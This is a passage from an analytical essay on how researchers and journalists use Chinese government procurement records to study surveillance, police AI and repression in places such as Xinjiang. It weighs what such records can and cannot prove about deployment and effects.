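Publishing a finding can lead officials to remove the evidence for it. After foreign researchers used population figures from Xinjiang as possible evidence of human rights violations, at least three local governments (Hotan, Hami and Tacheng) took down reports containing the data, according to MERICS. They later reposted the reports without the sensitive sections. These removals are better evidence of deliberate deletion than the procurement shortfall, because observers could compare the versions. A document still on an official site may therefore differ from the one officials first posted, which is another reason to save a dated copy.

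Batke told Bellingcat that researchers also risk losing access to information if they are too open about how they get it, but that secrecy keeps younger people from learning the work. "There is no good answer to this problem," she said. In 2020, ChinaFile compromised by naming the website and explaining its filtering rules, but giving only examples from its keyword lists. Another team could follow the procedure but could not reproduce the count of 76,375 exactly.

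Chinese officials have since come to treat collecting public information as a danger in itself. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, cites a 2022 State Council document that called for preventing leaks of state secrets "caused by data aggregation", a concern that regulations took up in 2024. The concern is that many harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined, much as Batke and Ohlberg combined procurement notices. If officials apply this reasoning to procurement, they will no longer consider it enough to check each notice for secrets before posting it.

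### Access in 2025 and 2026

Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through internet connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. About 10 percent of the sites used explicit geo-blocking, meaning they refused visitors with foreign internet addresses. Most of the other failures appeared to come from poor connections and fragmented infrastructure, so a page that won't load abroad is weak evidence of censorship and no evidence that anyone has deleted it.

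These figures cover government sites in general, so they don't show whether a particular procurement site will open. Provincial sites are the natural place to look for missing notices, but the figures suggest they may be unreliable from abroad, because Brussee found the blocking concentrated in small groups of provinces and prefectures. An office that wants bids from Chinese companies has to keep its notices visible to them, but it can still use geo-blocking to shut out readers abroad. Geo-blocking is therefore a more likely threat to this kind of research than an end to public notices.

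Checking a notice against other sources has also become harder. Company databases can help establish who owns the winner of a contract, but foreign users lost access to one of them, Qichacha, and to other important services in 2022 and 2023, according to Brussee. Many other Chinese platforms require a phone number tied to the user's real identity, which is especially dangerous for Chinese nationals and anyone with family in China.

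In ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (September 2026), Adrian Zenz of the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, who studies China's ethnic policy, compares the situation to the Cold War. He writes that sweeping data security laws now treat routine data-gathering inside China as potential espionage. He still argues that "retreat is not an option" and that research on Xinjiang can guide the study of closed places from outside. Xinjiang does show how much researchers can learn without fieldwork, but much of the early online evidence was available for only a few years, and a researcher starting today would depend heavily on what others had saved.

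Scholars who still work with people in China face other difficulties. In SWI swissinfo.ch's *Why Swiss China scholars can’t build the China expertise they need* (2026), Swiss researchers described being monitored and finding Chinese colleagues reluctant to talk. That same month, June 2026, Batke and two MERICS researchers, Katja Drinhausen and Daria Impiombato, held a workshop on research security for academics, journalists, think tanks and people in industry. ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026) announced the resulting MERICS report on 28 October. The three drew on the participants' experiences to make recommendations to scholars and their institutions for conducting research safely.

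## How other researchers have used procurement records

Human rights groups and scholars were reading Chinese procurement records before ChinaFile built its collection. Human Rights Watch analyzed police tenders from Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin for *China* (2017), which describes the "Police Cloud", mainly because those documents were public, according to Identity Week's *HRW warns over big data in China*. In February 2018, it used procurement documents, media reports and interviews to describe a predictive policing program in Xinjiang, according to Dawn's *China using personal data as repression tool in Xinjiang* (2018). The same year, Adrian Zenz found 73 bids, worth about $100 million, related to the region's re-education facilities, according to Northrop's *Open Source* (2022).

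### The New York Times investigation

In June 2022 The New York Times published an investigation that drew on more than 100,000 bidding documents, which ChinaFile had collected and shared exclusively with the Times. ChinaFile states that the research "built off" Batke and Ohlberg's 2020 study. That study had 76,375 notices, so either ChinaFile had gone on collecting or the Times counted attachments as separate documents.

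The New York Times used procurement records alongside data from a police system in Zhengzhou in *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019), and reported that police in three provinces had bought similar systems. ChinaFile's collection later let Times reporters look at the whole country.

Qian and colleagues spent more than a year on the documents. They also used evidence from outside the procurement system, drawn from interviews, company presentations, news reports and videos, and asked companies and police for comment. Muyi Xiao, one of the reporters, had previously worked at ChinaFile. According to Bouchard, Xiao said that reporting on the ground would have been "more ideal".

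The reporters found that all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions use phone trackers, and that at least 25 had built large databases of men's DNA. The Y chromosome passes from father to son with few changes, so one man's profile also helps police identify his male relatives across several generations. The reporters traced the earliest of these databases to Henan province in 2014.

As with ChinaFile's count of counties, one good document is enough to put a province on the list, however common or rare the equipment is there. Readers must also infer use from purchase, but that inference is fairly safe for phone trackers, because police across the country are unlikely to have spent seven years buying more and more of them without using them.

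Other findings depend on single documents. Police in one Guangdong county bought phone trackers hoping to detect a Uyghur-to-Chinese dictionary app, which would suggest that a phone's owner was Uyghur. That is good evidence of ethnic targeting, whether or not the trackers could find the app. Police in Fujian estimated that they had 2.5 billion facial images in storage at any one time, or about 60 per resident. If they meant images already held and not planned capacity, the estimate is evidence that the system was in use, which a contract award could not provide.

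The reporters also obtained an internal presentation from Megvii, a large surveillance contractor, showing software that gathers a person's movements, clothing, vehicles, phone information and social connections in one place. They found that Chinese police were already using the software, though *Four Takeaways* does not explain how they established that. A sales presentation alone is weak evidence that a product works. Megvii told the reporters it was concerned with making communities safer and "not about monitoring any particular group or individual". The Ministry of Public Security and five local police departments did not respond.

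Videos helped show the later steps between officials wanting a technology and the technology having an effect. Xiao searched the Chinese internet and found footage of officials taking DNA samples. Local governments often show off such technology on the news, and other people repost the clips. The footage shows officials taking the samples, which a contract could only show them preparing to do, though they chose what to film.

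A second Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *‘An Invisible Cage’*, was about software meant to predict crimes and protests. The reporters used hundreds of procurement documents, along with police research papers, patents and company presentations. Many of the documents came from ChinaFile, but IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance, supplied a set about software in Tianjin.

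Police in Tianjin bought that software from Hikvision in 2022. It scores petitioners on how likely they are to take their grievances to Beijing. The procurement document calls for a higher risk level if people "have low social status or went through a major tragedy". According to the document, the data will later be used to train machine-learning models, which suggests that the first version mostly followed rules written by people. Software described as "predictive" may therefore have learned from data or may only apply officials' assumptions.

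The reporters described the new technologies as "largely unproven" and looked for cases in which police had acted on an alert. In 2020 police in southern China reported that software had flagged a woman's marriage as suspicious. They investigated and refused to let her move to Hong Kong to join her husband. This is evidence that police used the software and that it affected what they did, but police have little reason to publicize their false alarms.

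The article also describes Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner who turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys train tickets to false destinations. Zhang said officers now come to his house whenever he turns off his phone. His account shows how surveillance burdens one person, but it can't establish which system prompted the visits or whether any of the purchases in the documents contributed.

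### Police AI in 2025 and 2026

Four more recent studies use procurement records to examine newer AI. Olcott's Financial Times article covers upgrades to police cameras. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, covers policing, courts and prisons. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, looks at how Chinese security bodies use DeepSeek's AI models. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, a Washington research group, traces surveillance suppliers. All four use the same kind of source as ChinaFile, but that alone doesn't show that ChinaFile influenced them.

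| Study | Procurement documents | Other evidence | What the claims concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olcott | More than a dozen | Interviews with people familiar with the contracts | Requests, with insiders' accounts of deployment |
| Ryan and colleagues | Individual documents, used as examples | Police posts, state media, academic research | Requests and awards, with officials' accounts of use |
| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of military notices naming DeepSeek | Military and police journals | Military requests and awards, police pilots |
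| Kondi | About 346,000 records, filtered by keyword | Corporate records | Contracts and who supplied them |

The Financial Times sample is small but contains specific requests. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a summary of the article, mentions a document from Yaodu in Sichuan that called for about 175 cameras with smart video analysis. A police tender in Datong listed Hikvision cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing. A Hikvision manager said officers could now find footage by typing a description.

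A dozen documents can show that some police forces want these features. The claim that local governments across China are deploying them depends much more on the interviews. The manager knows the product well but works for the company that sells it.

The upgrades are also hard to count because some agencies are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the servers behind them with computers that can run AI. A search for camera purchases would miss these upgrades, and the notice for the new computers might not mention surveillance. Keyword lists from 2020 would need new terms to measure police AI today.

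Ryan and colleagues examine one request in detail. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, sought an AI platform to process data that included 2,300 video sources. The software had to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", though the document did not specify which gatherings should do so. Baidu got the job. According to the document, law enforcement against illegal parking and street vendors would also be automatic "after the project is completed", but the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear what this looks like in practice.

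Ryan and colleagues rely on officials' own accounts for evidence of how police use these systems. Police in Jiujiang reported deploying more than 560 drones. A Ministry of Public Security newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Ryan and colleagues warn that both agencies and vendors have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and they do not try to check each claim. They argue that even gross exaggerations are useful evidence of what officials want. That argument holds for intent, but it does not support claims about what the systems do now.

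Their best evidence of use comes from outside procurement records. Two academics had inside access to Shanghai's 206 System, which helps police, prosecutors and courts handle criminal cases. Using data from 2018 to 2021, they confirmed, as no procurement notice could have, that decisions on matters such as arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

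Over six months, Cheung and Lau found dozens of military procurement documents that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. The military's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so the DeepSeek notices are a tiny share, but they show that military units wanted these particular models and were prepared to pay for them.

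The police half of the article relies on journal articles, including some from police academies. These describe DeepSeek analyzing video, combining case data and drafting incident reports. Cheung and Lau say that most applications are still pilots. They add that police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks, citing only Minxin Pei's 2024 book *The Sentinel State*. The book can support their point that police work still takes a lot of manpower, but it came out before police forces began announcing their use of DeepSeek in 2025.

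Kondi's study is the closest to ChinaFile's in scale. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that C4ADS reviewed 346,298 records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, including those of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that runs farms, companies and cities. The regional figures it lists add up to 900 more than that total. The total covers procurement records of all kinds, so it is not comparable with ChinaFile's 76,375 notices, which had already been filtered.

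C4ADS flagged a record if it contained at least two of 165 Chinese terms (Introvigne 2026, *The Paper Trail of Repression*). The aim was to exclude contracts that mention something like "big data" only in passing. ChinaFile also required two matches, but one had to be in the purchaser's name. The C4ADS rule can therefore flag surveillance purchases by schools, hospitals and telecoms companies. It can also flag a hospital's computer system if the paperwork mentions both big data and biometrics.

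C4ADS flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, and Public Security Bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of them, or 15 percent. In the summary, Kondi calls these bureaus the "primary procurers" of surveillance equipment across the four regions. They may well be the largest single group of buyers, but most of the flagged contracts in Xinjiang list other buyers. Some of those contracts may also be for police use. The difference from ChinaFile's 65 percent is at least partly due to the filters.

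C4ADS had 112,077 records from Xinjiang for September 2020 to April 2025, more per year than it had from Inner Mongolia. Offices in Xinjiang have evidently been posting many documents somewhere, so a general reluctance to post is a less likely explanation for why ChinaFile found only 176 surveillance notices from the region. However, ChinaFile's collection ended before the C4ADS records from Xinjiang begin. C4ADS also warns that the most sensitive contracts may not be public and that comparisons between regions are only indicative.

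Procurement records are better suited to Kondi's main question of who supplies the equipment. A contract award names the seller, so researchers can answer much of that question even if nobody knows how police used the goods. The leading supplier in Xinjiang had 14 of the flagged contracts, and the top three together had 31, so no company dominated by number of contracts. In Hong Kong, a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying the police with fingerprint and palm print identification systems. Tatlow asked Thales about its policy on dealing with repressive states but had not heard back.

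The seller is often a distributor, not the manufacturer. Kondi argues that this limits the reach of sanctions aimed only at named foreign manufacturers, and also recommends measures against distributors and end users. To find out who made the equipment, a researcher needs a product name in the contract or its attachments.

### The army as purchaser

The method also works for purchasers other than the police. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied what the Chinese military wants by examining more than 9,000 AI-related requests it published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, translated them with a language model, and checked the original Chinese when they analyzed the relevant ones. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems.

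Readers can't easily check it, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers didn't cite individual documents. An earlier team at the same Georgetown University center had taken precautions when it collected 66,000 tenders. According to Northrop, the team's program ran only during Chinese business hours and from Chinese internet addresses. The site still went down a few months before the team published.

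### From police contracts to later protests

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman tried to measure whether surveillance purchases reduce unrest, which the other studies cannot do. They identified police purchases of facial recognition AI among almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news reports. This let them compare purchases and unrest in the same places over time.

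They first found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. This makes the effect of the purchases hard to measure. If police buy cameras where they expect trouble, a simple comparison may show more protests in places with more cameras, even if the cameras work.

The economists partly addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but isn't affected by police purchases. If good weather usually brought four extra protests to places with few facial recognition contracts but only two to places with many, the purchases may have made it harder for people to protest when the weather was good. The economists found that weather that favors protest did lead to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology.

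This result is stronger evidence against the objection that purchases don't show effects than any single contract could be. If most of the equipment had never arrived or never worked, the contracts alone could hardly have reduced protests, so the result is indirect evidence that police deployed much of what they bought.

It is still only a partial answer, because local governments don't buy facial recognition at random, even though the weather is close to random. A government that buys it after a protest may also hire more officers, detain organizers or pressure employers, and any of these could weaken the link between good weather and unrest. The economists accounted for some other differences between places, such as wealth, but a general crackdown that came with the cameras is hard to rule out. Tighter control of the press could also produce part of the pattern, since their count includes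 only protests that reached the news.

The result also doesn't show how the technology worked. Police might have used it to identify and detain people, or people might have stayed at home because they expected to be identified. Yuchtman told the Times that a system that often sends officers to people's doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest even if its predictions are poor. The contracts date from before police began buying language models, so the estimate can't be applied to the systems that Olcott and Ryan and colleagues describe.
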